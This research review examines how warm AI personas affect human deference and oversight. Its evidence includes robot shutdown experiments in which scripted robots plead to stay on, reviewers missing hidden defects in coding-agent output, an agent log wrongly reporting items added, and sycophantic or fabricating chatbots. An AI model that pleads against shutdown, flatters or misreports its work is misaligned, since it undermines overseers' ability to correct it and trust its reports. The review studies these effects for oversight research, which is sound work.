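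Guyton concludes that people trusted the polite aid more in some respects, but the evidence is a single question about how confident students were that they could succeed *without* the aid. A higher score on that question shows self-confidence, not trust in the aid. Total trust was almost identical for the two versions, at 222 to 225 out of 400, but the total included both this question and the one about reliance, so a rise in reliance and a fall in self-confidence could have partly cancelled out.

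The differences are also less certain than the published significance tests suggest, because the tests treated each student's four blocks of 50 trials as if they came from four different people. Someone who does well in one block will probably do well in the next. The students were not trained overseers, and the aid's messages appeared only after each choice. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that an unfriendly system would make its overseers more independent.

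### Switching off a likeable robot

An overseer's last resort is to switch the system off. Researchers have studied this with robots, beginning with *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007). Participants played Mastermind, a code-breaking game, for eight minutes with help from iCat, a small robot with a movable face. The robot was either agreeable, kindly asking whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn. Its suggestions were either clever or poor.

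Participants knew beforehand that they would have to switch the robot off, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When they went to do it, every version of the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

All 38 people in the analysis switched it off. The table shows how long they took on average, in seconds.

| Robot's suggestions | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
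|---|---|---|
| Poor | 11.8 | 17.7 |
| Clever | 15.3 | 34.5 |

Bartneck and colleagues report that people hesitated almost three times as long before switching off the agreeable, intelligent robot as the disagreeable, unintelligent one, but that comparison combines the effects of agreeableness and intelligence. Averaged over robots that gave clever and poor suggestions, agreeableness added about 13 seconds, with a margin of error of about 10. Each group had only 8 to 11 people, and the researchers urge great care in interpreting the results. They also timed people until the dial was fully off, so someone who stopped to listen to the robot beg would count as hesitant even if they never doubted that they would switch it off.

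A larger experiment did not find the same pattern. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people plan a week and answer questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot that an experimenter secretly controlled. In the social version, Nao joked and talked about itself, saying, for example, "One time I ate a pizza as big as me." The functional version was polite but impersonal. Afterwards, a voice over the loudspeaker told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. For half of them, Nao then pleaded to stay on and said it was scared.

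Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. The robot's manner had no detectable effect on this decision (*p* = .24), but only 14 people left it on, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect.

Among those who did switch the robot off, hesitation went against the researchers' prediction. The figures are again average times in seconds.

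| Robot's manner | No plea | Plea |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 4.3 | 14.4 |
| Social | 5.1 | 6.2 |

People took longest to switch off the robot when it had been impersonal and then suddenly said it was afraid. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that this outburst clashed with people's earlier impression of the robot. Times in that group varied enormously, so a few very slow people may account for much of the difference. The comparison also excludes everyone who left the robot on, who were presumably the most reluctant.

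The two experiments differ too much for the second to count as a failed replication of the first. They used different robots, and Bartneck's participants were told to switch the robot off, whereas Horstmann's could choose whether to. Bartneck varied how considerately the robot made suggestions, while Horstmann varied how much it joked and confided. But together the experiments don't support a general rule that people find it harder to switch off a likeable robot.

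Participants liked the social robot more, and those who liked it more reported somewhat more stress after the decision. An overseer might therefore find shutting down a warm system unpleasant but still do it.

A plea also differs from a warm manner because it expresses the robot's fear, not good will towards the person. Some participants who left Nao on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next or worried about pressing the wrong button.

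### When switching off is an instruction

Overseers have a duty to act, so participants who are free to choose represent them poorly. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) came closer to that situation by telling 106 students in Hungary to switch off a Nao robot after finishing a task with it. As each student was about to do so, the robot asked them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirty-five students (33%) did not switch it off.

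Some students had supervised the robot by approving or forbidding its moves across a board, while others had worked with it as equals or had only talked to it. The share who left it on did not detectably differ between these groups (*p* = .78), though with about 35 people in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The supervisors were quicker to refuse the plea and slower to give in to it, so being in charge seems to have made refusal easier.

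Every student heard the plea, so the experiment can't show how many would have left a silent robot on. Almost nobody did so in Horstmann's experiment, even with a free choice, which suggests that most students who left Nao on did so because of the plea. Guiding a toy-sized robot across a board for ten minutes is also a very limited form of supervision. No student had professional training, and leaving Nao on would have done no harm.

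In Őrsi's experiment, students with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to leave the robot on. In Horstmann's experiment, the plea made people with favourable attitudes hesitate longer but had no detectable effect on people with very negative ones. Overseers who are enthusiastic about AI may therefore be easier to sway, whatever the system's manner.

People often follow clear instructions to harm a robot even when they feel sympathy for it. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which every participant followed orders to give a robot the maximum electric shock, although many felt compassion for it. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, most people hesitated for less than 25 seconds before getting up to hit the robot, and three refused. Even if an overseer doesn't refuse to act, such a delay could matter because a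 software agent could delete many files in that time.

People can also react strongly to a shutdown even when the machine has no warm manner and makes no plea. In *It was Tragic* (2025), people interpreted a robot arm's standard shutdown very negatively, as though the arm were dying. To isolate the effect of a caring persona, researchers would need to use the same shutdown for every version of the system.

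### Reviewing the work of AI agents

Most oversight of current AI systems involves reading what an agent has done and deciding whether to accept it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. In the instructions, the researchers warned participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

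They missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects (61%). In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a much better indicator of whether they had resolved a defect than their confidence was. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they resolved a defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't.

The results also suggest that knowledge of the subject helps overseers more than familiarity with the tool. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and even advanced programmers only 57%, though there were just six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

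Feedback may also help. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had fared, and the share of defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the increase. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

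*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with an agent that browses the web. In the first of three studies with 12 people each, participants asked the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another task, a participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order, although the browser showed only two.

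The researchers then designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors about two thirds of a standard deviation faster, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, the result shows that a change can make reviewers feel better about their decisions without improving those decisions much, which is also the concern about warm personas.

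In an earlier study in the series, people who thought a wrong answer was right often defended it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A plausible account of the work can apparently reassure reviewers even when the agent is not friendly.

Neither study varied the agent's tone, and none of the experiments on etiquette or robots tested a warm persona on professional reviewers. The claim that warmth makes overseers less careful therefore rests on an analogy with ordinary users. The analogy is reasonable, because reviewers clearly can accept bad work with confidence. But reviewers who miss most hidden defects may do so because they run only the obvious checks, and they might run the same checks if the agent were curt.

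A direct test would give reviewers the same code with either friendly or neutral messages from the agent. If friendliness doubled the odds of missing a defect, much as it doubled the odds of accepting a wrong answer in *The Decision to Verify*, the share of defects that reviewers missed would rise from 61% to about 76%. Researchers would need about 150 hidden defects in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, or roughly four times as many in total as Dissanayake and colleagues used. They would need more if each reviewer handled several defects. They should also include correct code to see whether friendliness made reviewers worse at judging code or just more willing to approve it.

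### Raters whose preferences train models

People who rate a model's answers also oversee it, because developers use their preferences to decide what the model should learn. If raters favour warmth over accuracy, their mistakes affect everyone who later uses the model. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop with agents, in which poor oversight becomes part of the training of later systems.

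The evidence they cite concerns agreement and satisfaction more than warmth. They cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that people prefer and trust sycophantic models, and Sharma and colleagues, who studied real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In some of these conversations, users' beliefs, values or actions became less well aligned with reality, yet the users rated the conversations favourably. These users were judging their own conversations, whereas paid raters often have written guidelines and no personal stake in the answer. To show that raters reward warmth itself, researchers would have to ask them to choose between answers that differ only in tone, and then between a warm but wrong answer and a plain but correct one.

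An invented example shows when such a preference would do harm. In a common method of training, raters compare two answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score, called a reward. If a share *P* of raters prefer answer A to answer B, then

reward of A − reward of B = ln [*P* / (1 − *P*)]

Suppose that 60% of raters choose the warmer of two equally accurate answers. Warmth then adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to an answer's reward. On easy questions, 80% of raters might choose the right answer over an equally warm wrong one, so accuracy adds 1.39. If the two rewards add up, a right answer without warmth still scores higher than a warm wrong one. On hard questions, perhaps only 55% of raters can pick out the right answer, so accuracy adds 0.20 and the warm wrong answer scores higher. A slight preference for warmth could therefore do the most damage on questions that raters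 are least able to judge, which users often can't judge either.

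## What happens over weeks of use with a caring persona

Raters judge an answer soon after reading it, but users may talk to the same persona every day for months. They can quickly come to feel close to it. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 163 people in Italy chatted with a language model for eight minutes. Those given a warm version felt closer to it than those given a factual one. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20 minutes of conversation.

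With longer use, people could defer either more or less to a caring persona. If Mayer and colleagues are right that benevolence matters more as a relationship develops, people should defer more as they grow attached to the persona. But if Mercier is right that people learn which signals to ignore, they should defer less as they notice its mistakes.

### Adjusting how strongly a model seeks a relationship

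*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. The researchers had 2,028 UK adults talk to the language model Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished.

The researchers first found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They then added some multiple of it while the model was writing. If *h* is the model's usual activity and *v* is this direction, the altered activity is

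*h′* = *h* + λ*v*

Each participant talked to a model at one of five settings of λ, which controls a change to the model's internal activity. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 it jokes, claims feelings and experiences of its own, and confides in the user, while at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. Participants could not easily undo this change, though they could have argued a model out of a written instruction.

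The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy debates. The table compares the relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking models | Relevance to deference |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | +2.7 | Direct, but mixed with companionship |
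| Helpfulness | +0.2 (not detectable) | Indirect |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | None by itself |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 | None by itself |
| How engaging the AI is | +7.4 | None by itself |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | None by itself |

The relationship-seeking models therefore had a much larger effect on how people felt about the AI than on how much they relied on it. The effect on reliance was only just significant (*p* = .042). Similar estimates in the trial suggest a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from near zero to about 5 points.

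The reliance score combines acting on the AI's advice, using information it provided, and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. A friendlier model could make people want to discuss their problems with it more without making them defer to it more. Participants reported their own reliance, and the researchers did not plant wrong advice or record whether people checked what they were told. A small rise in reliance with no rise in perceived helpfulness is what one would expect if people follow advice because it comes from a friend, but the trial can't show that they followed more bad advice.

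The comparison also covers a wider range of warmth than most chatbot experiments, because half of that range is colder than the default model. Some of the added reliance may come from the absence of coldness, as most of the added trust did in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues.

### What changed during the month

People gradually tired a little of the friendlier, relationship-seeking models and warmed to the more formal, relationship-avoiding ones. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the quick judgements developers often use for training overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking model in the long run.

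Attachment did not fade in the same way. Participants became sadder about ending conversations over the weeks, especially with relationship-seeking models, even though they felt less understood. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person shows this pattern. Wanting to talk to the AI more doesn't necessarily mean that participants believed it more.

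Reliance depended more on the topic than on the model's manner. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. This may be partly because a conversation about a difficult sister contains more advice to act on than one about UK policy.

Attachment peaked at a moderate level of sociability (λ = 0.5) and was lower at the maximum, perhaps because a machine that claims a rich emotional life makes people uneasy. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for sociability, and the median model from 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28. Many ordinary assistants may therefore already be fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

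### Expressive voices and agreeable advisers

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations with it. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

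Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use. These outcomes don't show whether people followed the chatbot's advice, so the trial provides little evidence about deference. It gives some reason to doubt that an expressive voice alone makes people dependent.

People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, regardless of their assigned condition. The extra use was voluntary, so people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more often.

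*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial of ChatGPT with a similar design. Participants said whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues, a measure closer to deference than loneliness is. According to the title, emotional support from AI shifts these preferences even in people who did not choose it. People who start taking problems to a chatbot give it more chances to influence them, but they may still weigh its answers carefully.

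Other long trials measure only wellbeing. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study of 12,365 French adults, half of whom had personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days. The chatbot users' loneliness rose and their life satisfaction fell compared with people who went about their normal days. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a supportive AI "friend" eased students' loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Neither study compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one.

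*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial that provides evidence on whether people hand over decisions to AI. Researchers assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks.

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, later searched the logs of 1,015 participants for messages that asked the AI for a judgement or decision. A user might ask whether their manager was unfair, rather than what would make criticism fair. Such requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic AI, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. The trend over the three weeks did not detectably differ between the AIs (*p* = .99).

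An AI that pushed back received just as many of these requests, so being agreeable evidently wasn't necessary to attract them. Perhaps people ask for more verdicts from an adviser that already has definite opinions. Asking for a verdict is also only the first step towards deference, because people can ignore the answer.

### Trust after errors

None of these trials included a planned series of mistakes, so they can't show whether users keep trusting a caring persona when it is wrong. The classic evidence on this concerns human likeness. In three experiments, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (*Almost human*, 2016) gave people advice from a computer, an animated character or a human, and gradually made the advice less reliable.

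de Visser and colleagues found that trust held up better when the adviser was more human-like, especially when people were more uncertain. When the advisers also made human-like attempts to repair trust, the differences between them largely disappeared. A plain computer can apparently keep people's trust after a mistake too, if it responds to the mistake as a person would.

Whether such resilience is good depends on why the adviser failed. If an assistant makes one odd mistake and then works normally, users who abandon it lose a useful tool. In these experiments the advice kept getting worse, so people who kept trusting it became less well calibrated. However, the experiments varied human likeness rather than warmth, and people might be less patient with a cold but human-like adviser.

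To lose trust for the right reason, people also have to notice that the advice was wrong. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to discount a bad adviser only when someone told them the right answers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that long use of AI may wear down the skills people need to find errors themselves. They draw on Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. Deference could therefore grow over months even if users don't become attached to the system.

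### How often Claude's users hand over their judgement

Trials can't easily capture rare cases in which people give an AI control over large parts of their lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. The researchers used language models to classify and summarise the conversations so that they did not have to read private messages.

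Anthropic calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to quit their job. Claude might mislead them about how well they suit other work, or lead them to weigh job titles above the creativity they actually care about. They might also send, unchanged, a cover letter Claude wrote that leaves out what motivates them.

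Deference alone doesn't count as disempowerment. A patient who defers to a good doctor may get exactly what they want. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it.

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
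|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

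These figures are approximate. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human on all but the severe ones.

Users were rarely passive. They asked Claude what to do, whether they were in the wrong, or what to write to a partner, and usually accepted the reply. Claude most often risked distorting their beliefs through sycophancy, and outright fabrication was rare.

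### Attachment, authority and cause

Sharma and colleagues also looked for conditions that might make disempowerment more likely. Severe attachment, in which users might say they don't know who they are without Claude, appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations. Severe "authority projection", which includes submitting completely to Claude's wisdom, appeared in about 1 in 3,900. Most attached users had bonded with the AI itself, not a character they had invented for it, and they most often treated it as a therapist or romantic partner.

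Conversations with stronger attachment or authority projection generally had more potential for disempowerment. They were also the most likely to show signs that disempowerment had occurred. In some of these cases, users had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

This link doesn't establish that caring personas lead people to defer, though one would expect to see it if they did. Someone who has Claude write every message to their girlfriend may become attached to it because of the help. A divorce could lead a person both to seek comfort from Claude and to ask it for decisions. The definitions also overlap. A user who tells Claude "you know better than me" is projecting authority onto it, and is probably also handing over a judgement. Since one model rated both from the same transcript, some correlation was almost guaranteed.

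The data consist of separate conversations, so the researchers couldn't follow users over months to see whether they became dependent. The researchers also didn't vary Claude's manner, so the study can't show whether a plainer Claude would have had fewer such conversations.

The researchers studied trends and satisfaction in a different sample, of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase could reflect changes in the models, in the people using them, or in which conversations people rate.

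Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with this potential more often than to conversations in general. They did so less often than in general when they appeared to have acted against their own values or judgement, probably because many of them expressed regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly, possibly because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

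Training a model directly on these ratings might therefore reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic's own preference model, which scores answers during training, did less harm than one would expect from the raw ratings. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the share of such replies much.

### Who is most affected

People in distress are the clearest concern. About 1 in 300 conversations with Claude showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and the potential for disempowerment rose with the user's vulnerability. Some warm models also make more mistakes when users say they are sad. But the long trials mostly studied the general population. Half of the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues talked about emotions for a month, which is not the same as being in crisis.

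The evidence on adolescents is even thinner. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that up to 70% of American teenagers have used AI for companionship, but their trial included only adults. *LLMs as Oracles*, by Cheng and colleagues, found in one dataset that people aged 34 and under asked for verdicts and decisions more than older people did. In another dataset, of 52 people, the difference was in the same direction but not significant (*p* = .06). Neither result shows how a 14-year-old responds to a persona that acts like a friend.

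People who already trust AI or feel warmly towards it may be more at risk of relying on it too much. Fang and colleagues found that greater trust in the chatbot and social attraction to it went with more emotional dependence and problematic use. In an experiment for *LLMs as Oracles*, participants described AI with a metaphor before discussing a decision with it. Each standard deviation of extra warmth in the metaphor was associated with 55% higher odds of asking the AI for a judgement or decision at least once. About 65% of participants did so, and the same increase in odds would raise that share to about 75%. Participants gave the metaphor before making any request, which makes it more plausible that warmth led them to ask, but people who like AI may also have used it more and be in the habit of asking.

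The 52 people in the smaller dataset donated chat histories covering up to four years. When a given person asked a personal question, the odds that they were asking for a verdict or decision rose by about 40% a year. Such requests did not detectably increase as a share of all their messages (*p* = .24), partly because people asked the AI to write personal messages for them less often. The models also changed greatly over those years, so growing attachment is only one possible reason for the trend.

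Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role they gave AI most often, and the group tended to underestimate how much they asked it to judge or decide for them. After seeing an analysis of their own messages, 19 said they intended to ask it to do this less. If other users misjudge themselves in the same way, trials that measure reliance on AI by self-report will underestimate it.

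## What the evidence implies for designing AI personas

Users who underestimate how much they defer to an AI can hardly correct for it, so the way developers design its persona matters a lot. Making every assistant curt and impersonal, the simplest precaution, would remove the benefits of warmth and might not make users more careful.

### The case for warmth

An adviser can only consider what people tell it. Someone embarrassed about how much they drink may not mention it, and may then get bad advice about their medication. A warm chatbot may get people to disclose more, although most experiments on warm chatbots measured what people accepted rather than how much they disclosed.

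People also need to accept good advice, and the decisions that Berger and colleagues analysed suggest they often don't. A cold manner could make this worse. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, coldness lowered trust, while extra friendliness hardly raised it. A developer who wants people to trust sound advice therefore has good reason to avoid coldness, but little reason to make an already friendly assistant friendlier.

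Feeling supported also matters in itself, especially to people in distress. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, includes an example of a user who says they have let everyone down and is thinking of suicide. OpenAI rejects a reply that opens by saying the assistant is not a therapist, and approves one that acknowledges the user's pain before giving crisis numbers. A person who feels brushed off might stop reading before they reach the numbers. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to respond to such users with empathy and be honest about its limitations as an AI.

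Making a persona unpleasant might not reduce deference. In Guyton's experiment, students relied more on the automated aid that blamed them for mistakes. More promising options change particular features of a persona or the way people use it. These options differ in how well researchers have tested them on people.

| Change | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Less praise, same attentiveness | Tests of greetings and emojis, but not of attentiveness alone |
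| Warm disagreement | A test of warm criticism; training models to give it is a proposal |
| Stated uncertainty | A test of people's choices in a trivia game |
| Plainer tone for serious tasks | Mostly stated intentions, with other differences between the versions |
| Tone controls for users | Already in use, with unknown effects on reliance |
| Prompts to check | Behavioural tests, mostly with simpler AI than chatbots |

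### Less praise, the same attentiveness

Developers could remove empty praise but keep the chatbot attentive to each person's situation. This might preserve most of the help and remove some of the unearned influence.

OpenAI already wants its models to show "frank, genuine friendliness" without becoming saccharine. In its example of a user who dreads Monday, it approves a reply that sympathises and suggests planning something small to look forward to. It rejects one that recommends an "epic breakfast", adds a coffee emoji and tells the user they've totally got this. It also tells models not to make unprompted personal remarks, such as complimenting the user's sense of style when asked about the weather.

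The evidence that removing warm cues from AI personas would reduce overreliance is mixed. People accepted more wrong answers from the warm chatbot in *The Decision to Verify*, but greetings alone hardly changed reliance in the trivia game by Zhou and colleagues. Removing warm cues might also make people accept fewer right answers.

Sun and Wang's results suggest that a chatbot that always agrees seems more sincere if it doesn't compliment the user, so a developer who removes the praise but leaves the constant agreement could make the problem worse. Attentiveness can also mislead users. In the financial study by Takayanagi and colleagues, participants did badly when an adviser had misunderstood most of their investor's preferences. A model that tailors its advice should therefore repeat back what it has understood so that users can correct it.

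### Training models to disagree warmly

If the main danger of warmth is that it leads a model to endorse false beliefs, the most direct remedy is to teach the model to contradict people kindly. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers could reward warmth and accuracy together during training, or train on examples of friendly but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They did not test either method, and they say it remains an open question whether such training can preserve both warmth and accuracy.

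The invented example about raters shows how the methods could work. On hard questions, warmth added 0.41 to an answer's reward and accuracy added only 0.20, so a warm right answer would score 0.61 and beat both a warm wrong one (0.41) and a plain right one (0.20). But a model may rarely produce warm right answers if few of the conversations it learned from combine friendliness with contradiction. Good examples of that combination would help. When the model still doesn't give a warm right answer, a separate bonus of more than 0.21 for verified accuracy would put the plain right answer ahead of the warm wrong one.

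People seem to take warm criticism seriously. When Cheng and colleagues had people read disapproving replies about a dispute, a warm tone did not detectably weaken the replies' effect. The replies were prewritten, so the experiment shows that friendly disagreement can work but doesn't show that training reliably produces it.

In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell of Anthropic similarly says that Claude can tell people things that are hard to hear, without being harsh, as "a way of exemplifying care for the person".

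An honest assistant could lose users to a flattering one, because people prefer sycophantic advice. It will also sometimes be wrong when it disagrees, and a kind correction may persuade someone to give up a true belief. Training should therefore include cases in which the user is right and the model changes its answer.

### Stating uncertainty and limits

Designers can also have a model flag the answers that need checking. OpenAI wants its models to express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does, and to do so more explicitly when the stakes are high. For a user who feels dizzy on standing up, OpenAI approves a reply that explains the most likely cause, mentions others and says when to see a doctor, and rejects one that simply says the user has orthostatic hypotension.

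In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, such wording had a large effect on how much players relied on the AI, but the players couldn't see the answers and had little else to judge by.

Hedging helps only if the model hedges more often on its mistakes than on its right answers. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and users accept 90% of its confident answers and 30% of its hedged ones. Assume again that users who reject a wrong answer find the right one, and that users who reject a right answer end up wrong. The two hedging assistants in the table each hedge 25 answers. The first hedges 15 of its 20 mistakes and 10 of its right answers, while the second picks which answers to hedge at random.

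| Assistant | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions users get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74% |
| Hedges mostly on mistakes | 66 of 80 | 9 of 20 | 77% |
| Hedges at random | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 65% |

Random hedging cuts overreliance but leaves users much less accurate, because they reject so many right answers. A developer who measured only how often users accepted wrong answers would count it as a success.

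Getting a language model to hedge in the right places is difficult. In their review of overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable estimates of a model's uncertainty are still hard to compute. Training on human preferences also pushes models towards sounding confident.

Users dislike needless warnings too. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in March 2026 reduced unnecessary caveats in ChatGPT's replies, and in August the company added a section to the Model Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The two changes are compatible, since a caveat attached to every answer can't help users tell which answers to check.

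### A plainer tone for serious work

Developers could also reserve a chatty manner for casual conversation and use a plainer one for medicine, law or code review. This would remove a cue unrelated to whether the work is correct. Users would lose little, because few people want cheerfulness when they are calculating a drug dose.

The evidence that looks strongest comes from Wadhwa and colleagues' study of Indian health workers, who said they would follow much less of the wrong advice from the formal chatbot than from the friendly colleague. But the chatbot and the colleague also gave different kinds of reasons, so tone may explain little of the gap.

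Formality could increase deference. Kapadia and colleagues found that people were most willing to follow financial advice written in a professional style. Designers who choose a plain tone should therefore avoid making it authoritative. A review tool might do better with a short factual note listing what the agent changed, what it tested and what it did not test.

OpenAI has adopted part of this idea as a default. Its models should sound like a colleague, not a close friend, unless the user or the setting calls for something more casual. According to OpenAI's guide to ChatGPT's personalities, choosing "Friendly" does not add a conversational style to code or a draft email. But the personality does affect the message around the code. When asked for a maze game, the "Quirky" version opens with "Nice, Pygame time" and an emoji, while "Efficient" has no introduction.

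That surrounding message may matter a good deal to reviewers, because it is often what they read first. None of the studies of reviewers varied the message's tone, so giving review tools a plainer tone is a sensible but unproven precaution.

### Letting users set the tone

Since December 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to set warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use to more, less or default, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported. Users who choose a friendly manner may find it easier to remember that it is a setting and not a sign of goodwill. This is a hypothesis, and the existence of the controls is not evidence for it.

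Changing the tone can also change the advice. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows job interview tips in two styles. The warmer version begins "You've got this" and recommends strong stories, practice and curiosity about the team. The cooler version also recommends researching the company and confirming logistics, which the warmer one omits. These are only short illustrations, and OpenAI intends the cooler setting to keep replies just as complete. But a user comparing the two versions might reasonably think the choice affected only the tone.

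Self-selection is a more serious problem, because the people who turn warmth up may be those most inclined to become attached to the AI, and they may not realise how much they defer to it. The default also still matters, since many people probably never open the settings.

### Prompts to check at the moment of decision

The remaining option is to keep the persona as it is and change what happens just before someone acts. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had invented. A drafting tool could prompt a lawyer to open each cited case before exporting the brief. Designers call such features cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think before they accept an answer. Simpler versions add an extra click or a disclaimer.

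Ibrahim and colleagues review research indicating that this kind of friction can reduce reliance. Much of the evidence comes from studies of AI that predicts a label, such as a diagnosis, so the effect may differ when a chatbot gives a fluent argument. People who are less inclined to think hard are also more likely to rely too much on AI, and they may be the quickest to click through a warning.

The timing of warnings probably matters. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers seemed to become more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. The effect of a general warning at the start of the day may fade just as fast.

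People stop reading prompts to check an AI's answers when the prompts appear often, and frequent prompts also make people slower to accept right answers. Designers should therefore save them for decisions that are hard to reverse or answers the model is likely to have wrong. Each prompt should ask for a specific check that the user can act on, such as "Open the source for this dose" for a nurse, rather than give a general warning like "AI can make mistakes."

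### Testing a persona before release

Developers don't need to guess which of these changes work. They can randomly assign people to a warm or a neutral version of an assistant and give both groups the same mixture of right and deliberately wrong answers. This produces four combinations, or cells:

| Version | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | How often do people accept and check them? | How often do people accept and check them? |
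| Warm | How often do people accept and check them? | How often do people accept and check them? |

The developer can use the acceptance rates to estimate *d′*, which measures how well people judge, and *c*, which measures how readily they agree. The developer can also use logs of the pages people open to see whether they checked less. A short questionnaire should be used to confirm that people found the warm version warmer, because a null result means little if they didn't.

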